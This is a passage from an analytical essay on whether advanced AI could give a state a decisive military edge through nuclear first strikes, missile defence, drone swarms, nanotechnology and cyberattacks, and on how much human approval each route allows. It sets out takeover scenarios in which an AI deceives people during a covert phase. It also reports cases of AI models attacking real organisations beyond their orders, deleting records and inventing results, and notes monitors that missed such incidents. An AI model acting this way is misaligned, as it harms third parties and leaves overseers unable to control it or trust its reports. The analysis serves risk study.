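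AI might contribute more by making missiles accurate enough to use much smaller warheads. Pimpale cites a 1986 study estimating that fallout from an attack on American silos would kill between 2.2 million and 14.9 million people. Pimpale thinks very small warheads might reduce the toll to tens of thousands. That seems optimistic, since many bomber bases are near cities. But if the estimate were even roughly right, it would weaken the reluctance that held Eisenhower back in the 1950s.

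### Intercepting what survives

The United States has 44 interceptors to defend the whole country against long-range missiles, and each has a 55% chance of stopping a warhead. Firing four at the same warhead raises the chance to about 96% (1 − 0.45⁴) if the misses are independent, but then there are only enough interceptors for 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 is about 63%. A single surviving submarine might carry 10 to 20 missiles with up to eight warheads each, for a total of up to 160.

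Pimpale's main addition is a fleet of about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles soon after launch, before they released their warheads. The fleet has to be so large because most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Pimpale assumes that stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit, so stopping ten fired in quick succession from the same place takes 100,000.

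The fleet would cost an estimated $20 billion. Half of this is for launching 100,000 interceptors of 1,000 kilograms each at $100 per kilogram, and half is for building them at $100,000 apiece. Both prices assume large savings. At the current launch price Pimpale gives, $1,600 per kilogram, the launches alone would cost $160 billion. Interceptors for a similar American project in the 1980s were estimated to cost roughly $0.9 million to $1.5 million each in today's money. At that build cost and the current launch price, the total would be about $250 billion to $310 billion. The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence, so it could probably afford the fleet even without the savings.

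The number of interceptors needed is a bigger problem than their cost. By Pimpale's ratio, stopping the 20 missiles on one submarine would require 200,000 interceptors in orbit. Cheaper ground-based interceptors would have to stop whatever got through, perhaps with lasers to help tell real warheads from decoys. Pimpale thinks these layers together could stop a few dozen surviving missiles but not an intact arsenal.

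Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI could develop a working first-strike capability in two to five years. Two years looks too short, because the plan depends on missile defences that Pimpale expects to take three to five years to build.

### Would it work against a prepared opponent?

The political scientist James Fearon thinks AI-designed weapons wouldn't break nuclear deterrence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that advanced AI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody can fully test either in the real world. An opponent can also use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find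 other ways to deliver its weapons.

Fearon and Pimpale disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Fearon considers a rival that has arranged its forces well, while Pimpale's most feasible case is a rival caught unprepared in peacetime. Pimpale requires only a defence that can deal with a badly weakened retaliatory strike, not a perfect one. Pimpale also accepts that coordination is a serious problem, because several branches of the armed forces would have to prepare for months without a leak.

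Fearon's point about testing is still hard to answer. Engineers could test an interceptor against a dummy missile, and a navy could check its submarine tracking against boats it was already following. These tests wouldn't show whether all the systems would work together on the first attempt. An error that would be minor in most wars, such as losing track of one submarine for a day, could lead to the destruction of several of the attacker's cities.

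World domination also requires more than disarming one country. A Chinese attack on the United States might bring in Britain and France, which have their own nuclear weapons and a treaty commitment to their ally. An American attack on China would surely lead Russia to raise its alert level, if it hadn't already. Pimpale mostly sets the smaller nuclear powers aside for lack of space, but they would add to the number of things an attacker had to get right.

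A capability that doesn't work could still cause a war. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, so fear of a coming first strike could lead a country to attack preventively. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think such an attack is especially likely if the leading country can't credibly promise not to use its advantage to dominate others.

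### How much time AI could save

Most of the obstacles so far are engineering problems that AI could help solve faster. Amdahl's law, which Gwern used to argue that people slow down fast decisions, also limits how much AI can shorten a weapons programme.

Suppose experiments and construction take 20% of the programme's time and AI can't speed them up. An AI that did the other work ten times faster would make the whole programme about 3.6 times faster, because 1/(0.2 + 0.8/10) is about 3.6. Even an infinitely fast AI would make it only five times faster, so a ten-year programme would still take two years.

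Human approval would add little time. If people took a further 2% of the original ten years to make decisions, or about ten weeks, the maximum speedup would fall from 5 to about 4.5, and the programme would take two years and ten weeks instead of two years. Even a country in a close race might accept that delay rather than build a weapon that nobody had reviewed.

The same law can constrain the defender more than the attacker. Software for detecting submarines can improve in months, but a new submarine has to be built in a shipyard. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, which builders started in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. The navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Pimpale thinks a new submarine would take five to seven years even if extremely advanced AI did most of the design and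 engineering.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, imagines that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The world would then have a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. The paper offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup is possible only if experiments and other work that AI can't speed up take no more than 10% of the original research time. That may be true of signal processing, but it seems unlikely for sensors that engineers have to build and test at sea.

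Manufacturing is probably the largest uncertainty. Pimpale notes that much of the knowledge needed to make complicated hardware reliably isn't written down, which makes it hard for AI to learn. An AI might design an excellent interceptor in a week but be little help in fixing the production problem if the first thousand had faulty seals.

### What people could still approve

In the building phase, the AI could stay at the lowest level of independence. It would propose designs, suggest experiments and write software for people to test. It would need computers and perhaps some laboratory equipment, while the state would own the factories, shipyards and launch sites. Many organisations would have to use the AI's work, but they could all require it to get permission before acting.

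The use phase is more mixed. The table applies the four levels of independence to each part of the plan, and to drone swarms.

| Capability | Least independence the AI needs in use | What a person can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines and launchers | Acts under later review, sorting signals around the clock | Whether to treat a detection as a target |
| Striking first | Advises | Whether to attack, when, and what to hit |
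| Intercepting missiles | Acts alone once switched on | When to switch it on, and which launches it may attack |
| Fighting with drone swarms | Acts alone when communications fail | Where and when to send them, and what they may attack |

People can keep full control of the decision to launch a first strike. The attacker chooses when to strike, so a president could consider a plan for weeks and still reject it. Once launched, the missiles would follow their programmed courses, and no AI would need to make new decisions.

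Interception is different because time is short. A defender trying to hit a missile while its engines burn has only the first few minutes of its flight, and a submarine can fire about one missile a minute. The warhead then spends up to about 20 minutes in space, which might allow an officer to approve a small number of shots. Once it re-enters the atmosphere, the defender has less than 30 seconds.

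This problem is much older than modern AI. The American Sprint missile, which the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s, reached ten times the speed of sound in under five seconds to hit warheads moments before they landed. Nobody could have approved each shot then either. Missile defence does require a machine to act independently, but only to recognise a warhead and hit it. The machine doesn't have to choose goals, recruit people or acquire resources.

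An attacker can also switch its defences on just before it strikes, so the person responsible needn't decide in a hurry. A country would have to leave its system on all the time if it feared a surprise attack, or if it had already won and wanted to stop everyone else from launching missiles. A mistake could then be serious, because an orbital interceptor that destroyed a harmless rocket would look like an act of war.

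A harder problem for human command is that the approval may mean little. Suppose an AI system reports that it has located every enemy submarine. The president can refuse to attack, but can do little to check the report beyond asking how accurate the system has been before. Advisers could help by having separate teams track the same submarines with different methods and compare the results. But if the case for attacking depends entirely on an analysis that no human can follow, the president has to trust the AI when deciding whether to attack a nuclear-armed enemy.

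### Drone swarms

Large numbers of cheap drones are another way to turn AI into military power. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes a RAND analysis that uses a mathematical model from the time of the First World War. In the model, 950 simple drones defeat an opponent with better ones.

The model is presumably Lanchester's square law. It assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit, so each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still fighting. If side A has A units of effectiveness α, and side B has B units of effectiveness β, then dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA. So αA² − βB² stays constant during the battle, which means a force's strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers.

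If 950 cheap drones meet 300 expensive ones, each expensive drone has to be about ten times as effective to make the fight even, because (950/300)² is about 10. With equal budgets, a drone that is ten times as effective is therefore worth buying only if it costs less than about 3.2 times as much. This favours cheap drones in many cases, but not all. The calculation also assumes that every drone can reach any enemy, which real drones can't always do.

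*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), the RAND report behind that account, recommends that the American military look for ways to use AI with mass and deception. Both could help a defender as much as an attacker. For example, a thousand convincing decoys might protect a few dozen missile launchers better than any armour.

People could design and build a drone swarm in the same way as an interceptor, with AI advising them and a state's factories making the drones. Using the swarm depends heavily on communications. One person taking ten seconds to approve each of 950 attacks would need more than two and a half hours, but 100 operators could finish in about a minute and a half, so the number of attacks alone doesn't rule out human approval. If an enemy jams the radio links, however, operators can't approve attacks, and the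 drones have to act alone or turn back.

A drone swarm that won every conventional battle would still not be decisive against a nuclear power. Fearon argues that even a country with an enormous AI-driven lead in wealth and conventional weapons couldn't safely invade a nuclear peer. To be decisive, drones would have to help find or destroy the nuclear forces themselves. Pimpale prefers satellites for finding mobile launchers, because aerial drones are slow and Russia and China have strong air defences.

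Underwater drones look more useful because they are cheaper and faster to build than the crewed submarines that now do most of the trailing. They would need a good deal of independence, because seawater absorbs nearly all radio signals. A drone following a submarine under the ice would have to decide for itself how to keep up, but not whether to attack, and its commanders could leave it unarmed. However, the other side might notice the drones. Soviet submarines used to lead their pursuers past friendly ships and sensors, and any country that discovered drones trailing its missile submarines would regard them as a serious threat.

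### What the defender could do

The defender can see much of this coming. Nobody could hide 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and a large system for detecting submarines would be hard to pass off as something else. The simplest response is to build more nuclear weapons and keep more of them on alert. China's arsenal has already grown from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, according to Pentagon estimates that Pimpale cites. Putting more missile submarines at sea and more missile trucks on the road would also help.

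Pimpale thinks the attacker's better AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent the next. This seems right for software but less convincing for hardware. Mesh tunnels take months to put up, while the satellites that might detect a truck's exhaust through the mesh would take years. However, sealed tunnels or electric launchers would cost the defender far more than mesh and remove much of the benefit of having cheap missiles that could go anywhere.

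*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States focus on surviving rapid changes in AI instead of trying to win a race. It recommends making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. A weaker country could also threaten to sabotage the leader's AI programme, or negotiate while it still had something to offer.

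Some countermeasures could take people out of command on the defending side. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, despite recent assurances from several countries. A state that expects only five minutes' warning may not trust its leaders to respond in time. The attacker could therefore keep a person in charge of every major decision and still push its rival into automating its launch decisions.

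The Soviet "Dead Hand" system is the usual precedent, but sources disagree about how automated it was. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats it as an example of automating launch decisions. According to Pimpale, it only passed launch authority to officers in a bunker if the leadership went silent, and the Soviet Union rejected a fully automatic version because it risked accidental war. If Pimpale's account is correct, even a government that expected to lose its leaders in a first strike wanted a person to make the final decision.

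### Does military power depend on mass adoption?

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe raise a more general objection in *Engines of power* (2023), which compares AI with electricity. Such general-purpose technologies tend to change military power gradually, as they spread through a country's economy and armed forces. Citing this work, Katzke and Futerman write that if AI spreads as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the country that leads in developing it won't necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. Its rivals would have time to adopt the technology and stay roughly level.

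Military officials tend to agree that adoption matters. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military assimilates it. He compared an organisation that can't assimilate AI to someone sitting in front of a feast with their jaw wired shut.

A disarming strike may require less widespread adoption of AI than general military superiority. The army wouldn't have to reorganise every regiment around AI if a few agencies could build the satellites, interceptors and improved missiles. The Manhattan Project changed the balance of power without first changing the whole American economy. But it produced only a few bombs by the end of the war, whereas Pimpale's plan calls for hundreds of thousands of interceptors. That takes suppliers, skilled workers and launch crews across much of a country's industry,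 so Ding and Dafoe's objection is strongest against the missile defences that the rest of the plan depends on.

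## Would nanotechnology need an AI that acts alone?

A government could probably develop advanced nanotechnology with an AI that only gave advice, if the technology is possible at all. An AI working in secret would have to act alone from the start and make an unfamiliar machine work after very few experiments. The main disagreement about this route is whether an AI could do that.

### Factories that build factories

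Pimpale's disarming strike depends on a country having a large industry, but Drexler's version of nanotechnology would make that matter much less. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he imagined "molecular assemblers", devices that position reactive molecules so that they bond in the right place. He later renamed the goal "molecular manufacturing" because people had started using "nanotechnology" for many other kinds of small-scale work.

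Drexler explained the idea in an exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley, which Baum presents in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003). He pictured a factory that would fit on a desk and could make more factories, among other products. Conveyors would carry molecular parts to positioning devices, which would join small parts into larger ones under computer control. The smallest devices would perform mechanosynthesis, pushing reactive molecules together instead of leaving them to collide in a liquid.

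Such factories could be very productive. Drexler argued that moving parts a million times smaller can operate a million times as often, which raises output per kilogram of machinery by the same factor. Output would grow further if the factories copied themselves. If each factory takes time T to build a copy, one factory becomes 2^(t/T) factories after time t. One kilogram of machinery that doubled every day would grow to about a million tonnes in 30 days, given enough energy and raw materials.

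The daily doubling is only an illustration, since nobody has built such a factory, but it shows why a large industry would no longer guarantee military strength. A rival with a thousand times as much machinery would be only ten doublings ahead (2^10 is about 1,000). Drexler told Smalley that in a competitive world, failing to develop the technology "would be equivalent to unilateral disarmament".

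### Is it possible?

Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules, thought assemblers were physically impossible. He argued that an assembler's fingers, being made of atoms, would be too bulky to control every atom in a reaction ("fat fingers") and that the atoms would stick to them ("sticky fingers").

Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers. Like enzymes, they would bring together whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and can't make steel or a silicon crystal, so a dry factory would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler answered that precise positioning could do the job of the liquid, and that designers could choose reactions that worked. Smalley expected the list of such reactions to be very short, because pushing two molecules together would usually produce the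 wrong result.

Over the next two decades, experiments gave little support to Drexler's ideas. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that set out in the early 2000s to build a diamond-based nanofactory, hoped to have commercial ones by 2030. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 review by a computational physicist, found that nearly all of the group's work was theoretical. The one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond, got a few blurred images and switched to silicon. The reviewer guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current pace, if they were possible at all.

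Some of that pessimism is now out of date. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues moved pairs of carbon atoms from "tool" molecules to chosen places on a silicon surface (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). They worked at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which images a surface using a tiny electric current. Their largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms. They also attached second pairs to pairs already in place to make chains of four.

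Building two of these chains side by side took four transfers, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. If failures are independent, the whole sequence would succeed in about 70% of attempts. So at least one useful reaction on Smalley's list works reliably, but this is still far from a factory. A machine that took a million transfers to build, with no way to repair mistakes, would have an even chance of being built correctly only if fewer than one transfer in 1.4 million failed. The team's most reliable step failed about once in 37 attempts.

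Biology offers another starting point, because cells already contain molecular machines that copy themselves. Drexler's own plan begins with self-assembling molecules in liquid and uses them to build more precise tools. AI has made this first stage easier. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for computational protein design and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. Designers still have to make and test their proteins, though, and a working protein doesn't solve the problems of dry chemistry. The reviewer doubted that a wobbly biological arm would place atoms any better than a microscope does.

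### What automated laboratories can do

AI has also begun to run the experiments. SciTechDaily's *AI Breakthrough in Nanotechnology Shatters Limits of Precision* (2025) describes a project at Graz University of Technology to develop an AI that positions molecules without human help. A person takes a few minutes to place one simple molecule, and interesting structures may require many thousands of complex ones.

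Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US have since automated much of this work. Their system learned by trial and error to push carbon monoxide molecules across a copper surface, according to Techno-Science's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*. It arranged 37 of them in a honeycomb, using about 900 operations over more than 25 hours. The pattern had the electronic behaviour the researchers wanted. An operator still has to repair the microscope's tip from time to time.

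At about 40 minutes per molecule, one microscope would take 77 years to place a million molecules, so Drexler's plan depends on huge numbers of tiny machines working in parallel.

Another system at the laboratory makes thin films and chooses each experiment based on the results of the last. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Researchers harness AI for autonomous discovery and optimization of materials* says that it does so without human supervision. People still choose the goal and can look at the results afterwards, so this is action under later review. This autonomy is easy to allow because a badly made film harms nobody.

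People could keep more control without losing much speed. If someone had taken ten seconds to approve each of the 900 operations, the honeycomb would have taken two and a half hours longer. Alternatively, they could have approved the plan for the whole honeycomb in one decision.

### An AI that works in secret

In Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario, an AI with internet access orders custom-made biological molecules. It then bribes or persuades someone to combine them, and that person doesn't know they are dealing with an AI. The result is a crude factory that builds better machines. Those machines copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at once.

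Bostrom discusses an earlier version of this story in *Superintelligence*. His broader takeover scenario doesn't depend on nanotechnology. In it, the AI pretends to be cooperative during a covert phase and may kill people at the start of an open phase to remove opposition (*Superintelligence 8*). Yudkowsky presents his scenario as a lower bound on what a superior intelligence could do, so a flaw in one step wouldn't persuade him that people were safe.

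In this version the AI acts alone in both phases. This is true even with a person in the laboratory, because someone who doesn't know what the project is can't meaningfully approve it. The AI seems to need little more than a computer, some money and one or two helpers.

Developing nanotechnology in secret is harder than it looks, because designing the machines might take enormous computing power, which an escaped AI may not have. One reader of *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* described a vicious circle in which the AI needs nanotechnology to build its own computers and needs those computers to design the nanotechnology. The AI might get around this by stealing computing time, but that would give people another chance to notice it.

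An AI that killed everyone would also have to replace the people who run power stations and make computer chips. *Making Nanobots* points out that pandemics or nuclear war might be easier ways to kill people, but would leave the AI with no practical way to keep itself running. So its nanotechnology would have to do the work of a whole economy. A state already has workers and power stations, so it could gain a large advantage from much more limited machines.

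### A programme that people approve

If a government or company authorises the work, it sets the goal, the AI proposes designs and experiments, and people decide which to carry out. Drexler told Smalley that molecular manufacturing would take a coordinated engineering effort, since separate science projects wouldn't add up to a factory. Such an effort would probably be much closer in scale to the Manhattan Project than to one person working in a lab.

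As with missiles and interceptors, the AI could stay at the lowest level of independence throughout the building phase. It could also run at a single secure site, no matter how many people worked on the programme.

Building nanotechnology might not need an AI with broad abilities either. Yudkowsky has suggested that a project trying to build it would be safer, though probably still doomed, with an AI that thought only about nanotechnology and never about people or other AIs. Such an AI would be of little use for building nanotechnology in secret, which depends on deceiving suppliers and helpers.

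### How many experiments would it take?

*Making Nanobots* argues that even a superintelligence would need a long series of experiments to build nanomachines. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time only because the behaviour of every chip on it is already well known. Nobody knows the parts of a nanomachine that well. Physicists know the relevant laws, but solving the equations exactly for a large system would take far too much computing, so they use approximations and check them against experiments. An AI couldn't easily disguise the experiments as unrelated research, because it would need data about nanomachines in particular.

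Yudkowsky replied that in 2008, similar reasoning would have led people to conclude that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2 later did so for many proteins, though it was far from superintelligent. He added that a designer doesn't need to understand every molecule and can choose ones that are unusually easy to predict. Engineers do something similar when they make a bridge stronger than their calculations require.

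The second point seems stronger than the first. AlphaFold 2's success depended on training data from more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, but nobody has comparable data on machines that don't exist yet.

Cowie and colleagues' work is a small example of what calculations can miss. As the microscope pulled a tool molecule away, either of two bonds could break, and only one break would leave the carbon behind. The team calculated almost equal energies for the two bonds, 5.20 and 5.14 electronvolts. In the laboratory, 327 of 351 attempts produced the intended structure, so the right bond must usually have broken. One unwanted structure also kept appearing, and the team has two explanations for it but can't yet tell which is correct. A superintelligence might have predicted these results, but the people who designed the experiment had to run it to find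 out.

Small uncertainties add up when nobody can test the parts. Suppose a design relies on 50 independent predictions, and a single wrong prediction ruins it. If each prediction has a 95% chance of being right, the design has an 8% chance of working. At 99%, the chance is 61%. Backup mechanisms would improve the odds, and testing each part separately would improve them much more. The evidence so far suggests that building the first machine of a new kind would take many experiments, though nobody knows how far a superintelligence could reduce the number.

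If nanotechnology does take many experiments to develop, the speed of laboratory work will limit progress. To finish 60 years of work in five, an AI would have to speed up the whole programme twelvefold. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if everything the AI can't accelerate, including deliveries and sample preparation, makes up no more than about 8% of the original time. People would also have many chances to refuse to help, because somebody has to supply the materials and run the equipment. The reviewer expects that people would have a good chance of detecting and stopping a secret project if they looked for one.

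One reader of the review imagined a million superintelligences with an obedient nation working for them, and guessed that they would have about a 50% chance of producing a powerful nanofactory. The reader thought the superintelligences could build an automated laboratory within a couple of years, using people only for manual work. The reviewer thought experiments would still slow them down. But a project with a whole nation behind it would hardly be secret, and it would count as authorised only if someone in that nation could still call it off.

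If a few experiments are enough, human approval becomes less useful for a different reason. The AI might present a nearly finished design, and its owners would have few earlier results to judge it by. They could refuse to build it or insist on testing each component first, even if the AI didn't need the results. Testing would delay them and might not reveal harmful behavior that appears only in the complete machine.

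### Once the machines are released

How independently the machines behave is a separate question from whether an AI must act alone. Drexler told Smalley that his proposed factories would contain no swarms of roaming, self-copying robots. A government could keep such a factory in a guarded building and use it to make missiles or sensors. It would face the same decision about using them as if they had come from an ordinary factory.

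Nobody could approve the actions of trillions of machines copying themselves outdoors, but those machines wouldn't necessarily be intelligent. Bacteria copy themselves without making plans, and a simple machine might do the same.

| What people build | Decisions left after it starts | What a person can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Factory that stays in one place | None about targets | What it makes, and how people use the products |
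| Self-copying machines with a fixed programme | Almost none | Only whether to release them |
| Self-copying machines that wait for signals | When the whole population should act or stop | Those decisions, as long as the signals arrive |
| Self-copying machines that search for targets | A very large number | Where to release them, and what counts as a target |

*Making Nanobots* notes that if the nanomachines were living cells, they would need a communication network to run complex software or contact the AI, and that developing one would be a huge research project in itself. Without a network, each machine would have to carry its instructions with it. Yudkowsky considers it a very hard alignment problem to make machines that move through the open environment and find particular targets without harming people or infrastructure.

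Even a fixed programme could go wrong through copying errors. Suppose the designers include an instruction to stop after 40 doublings, and each new copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it. Forty doublings turn one machine into about 1.1 trillion, so by then roughly a thousand copying errors would have removed the instruction. Those machines and their descendants would keep multiplying after the rest had stopped.

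## How much of a decisive cyberattack would the AI have to carry out itself?

Unlike missiles or nanotechnology, a cyberattack needs no factory, and AI agents can already carry out most of an attack without help. People could still choose the targets and timing and review the security flaws the AI planned to use, but inside a defended network the AI would have to make most of the decisions itself. Even a very successful cyberattack probably wouldn't be decisive unless the attacker followed it with military force.

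### Finding flaws and using them

An attacker first looks for a flaw in a rival's software or in how it is set up, then uses the flaw to get in and steal, disrupt or destroy something. The search belongs mostly to the building phase, because an AI can examine copies of the software on computers belonging to the AI's owner, who can take weeks to decide what to do with the results.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a search in which a model found a mistake in the setup of a shared computing system. The mistake let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. The attack combined five steps and cost less than £150 in computing to find. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, although a routine review would probably have missed it. An AI that only looks for flaws can therefore remain an adviser, with people checking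 what it finds.

Using a flaw is different because the attacker usually can't see the whole network in advance. Each discovery affects the next step, and a defender who notices the intruder may cut it off. If the AI has to wait for a person at every step, the defender has more time to notice. An AI running inside a system with no outside connection can't ask anyone.

OpenAI includes independent action in its definition of "Critical" cyber capability, the most dangerous level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level.

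### How far agents get without help

AISI measures how well models can hack on their own with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over from start to finish. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a simulated company network, which was small and weakly defended. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on that network and 3 of 10 on a simulated industrial control system.

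By December two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder range called Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has three separately managed parts, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. The models had to take control of the research systems with no login details, no internet connection and no instructions beyond the goal.

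GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed, and an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed and tested hypotheses about the defences, and built or repaired their own tools.

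Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- The machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to alerts.
- A setup error let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation.
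- The network was small, with no real users, old equipment or cloud services.

The starting position matters a good deal. AISI described it as one of "assumed compromise", meaning the test began as if an intruder had already got part of the way in (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

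AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance might improve them. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, but he says the test doesn't show that they could evade a capable security team.

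An outside test supports his caution. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had an average success rate of 100% at attacking simulated networks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But its score for avoiding detection was 52%, almost unchanged from Sol's 51%, and the model failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. A spy who is caught after copying files may still have succeeded, but an attacker preparing to disable a whole country has to stay hidden in many networks at once.

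These tests measure how little human help the models need, which doesn't tell us how much human control an attacker could keep.

### A spying campaign with a few human decisions

The best evidence on human control comes from a real operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

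Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic estimates that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen logins to get deeper into the target's systems, and decided which data to take.

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding, testing and using a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked through a database for two to six hours, and a person took five to twenty minutes to approve what it would copy. Claude therefore acted after approval at the main stages and worked alone between them, often making several requests per second.

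These approvals slowed the attackers only slightly. If Claude took four hours and the reviewer took ten minutes, the review was 4% of the total. But by Amdahl's law, an AI 100 times as fast would make the whole operation only about 20 times as fast if the review still took ten minutes.

Human approval could still work on a much larger scale. Suppose a state wanted to attack 1,000 organisations, and each attack required five decisions of ten minutes. The decisions would take about 830 hours, which 100 officers could finish in a little over eight hours each. But ten minutes may not be enough to understand the consequences, especially if the target runs a power grid.

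The approvals also helped the attackers catch mistakes. Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented results, including logins that didn't work, so people had to check its claims. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully independent attacks. More recent models may make fewer such errors, but the Zero Energy results don't establish this, because a simulated network makes it clear whether the attack has worked.

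The attackers had to deceive Claude as well as supervise it. They told it that it was helping a legitimate security firm test its defences, and they split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude could do most of the work without sharing their aims or even knowing them. The attackers also depended on Anthropic, which banned their accounts. A state running its own model could avoid that dependence.

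### When the AI goes beyond its orders

Letting an AI work alone for hours can lead to attacks that nobody approved. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. None of the prompts specified which systems the models could attack.

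The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which put malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used logins from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

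Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed it had permission because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to continue, so clearer orders might have prevented this incident, though they might have done less to stop Mythos 5.

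Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they were doing. That is somewhat reassuring about the risk of an AI takeover, but it would be less reassuring to a government at war. An AI that went too far in pursuing its assigned target could damage a neutral country's hospitals or attack a power the government wanted to keep out of the war.

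Reading the AI's explanations afterward may not reveal the problem. When Anthropic described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the targets were simulated. Its September assessment concluded that the company had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. One kind of automated monitor would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

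Other models and testers have had similar problems. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one security test. AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in later simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The model later solved Zero Energy.

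In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Even 30% would be far too high for a military operation with hundreds of targets. But the test deliberately put the models in a situation with no permitted solution, so 30% isn't an estimate of how often they would exceed ordinary orders.

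### What would the attack have to achieve?

A country could still launch missiles from a submarine after a cyberattack had shut down its banks and power stations, though some people have likened the damage cyberweapons could do to that of nuclear weapons, as CSBA, a Washington think tank that studies defence strategy, noted in 2012.

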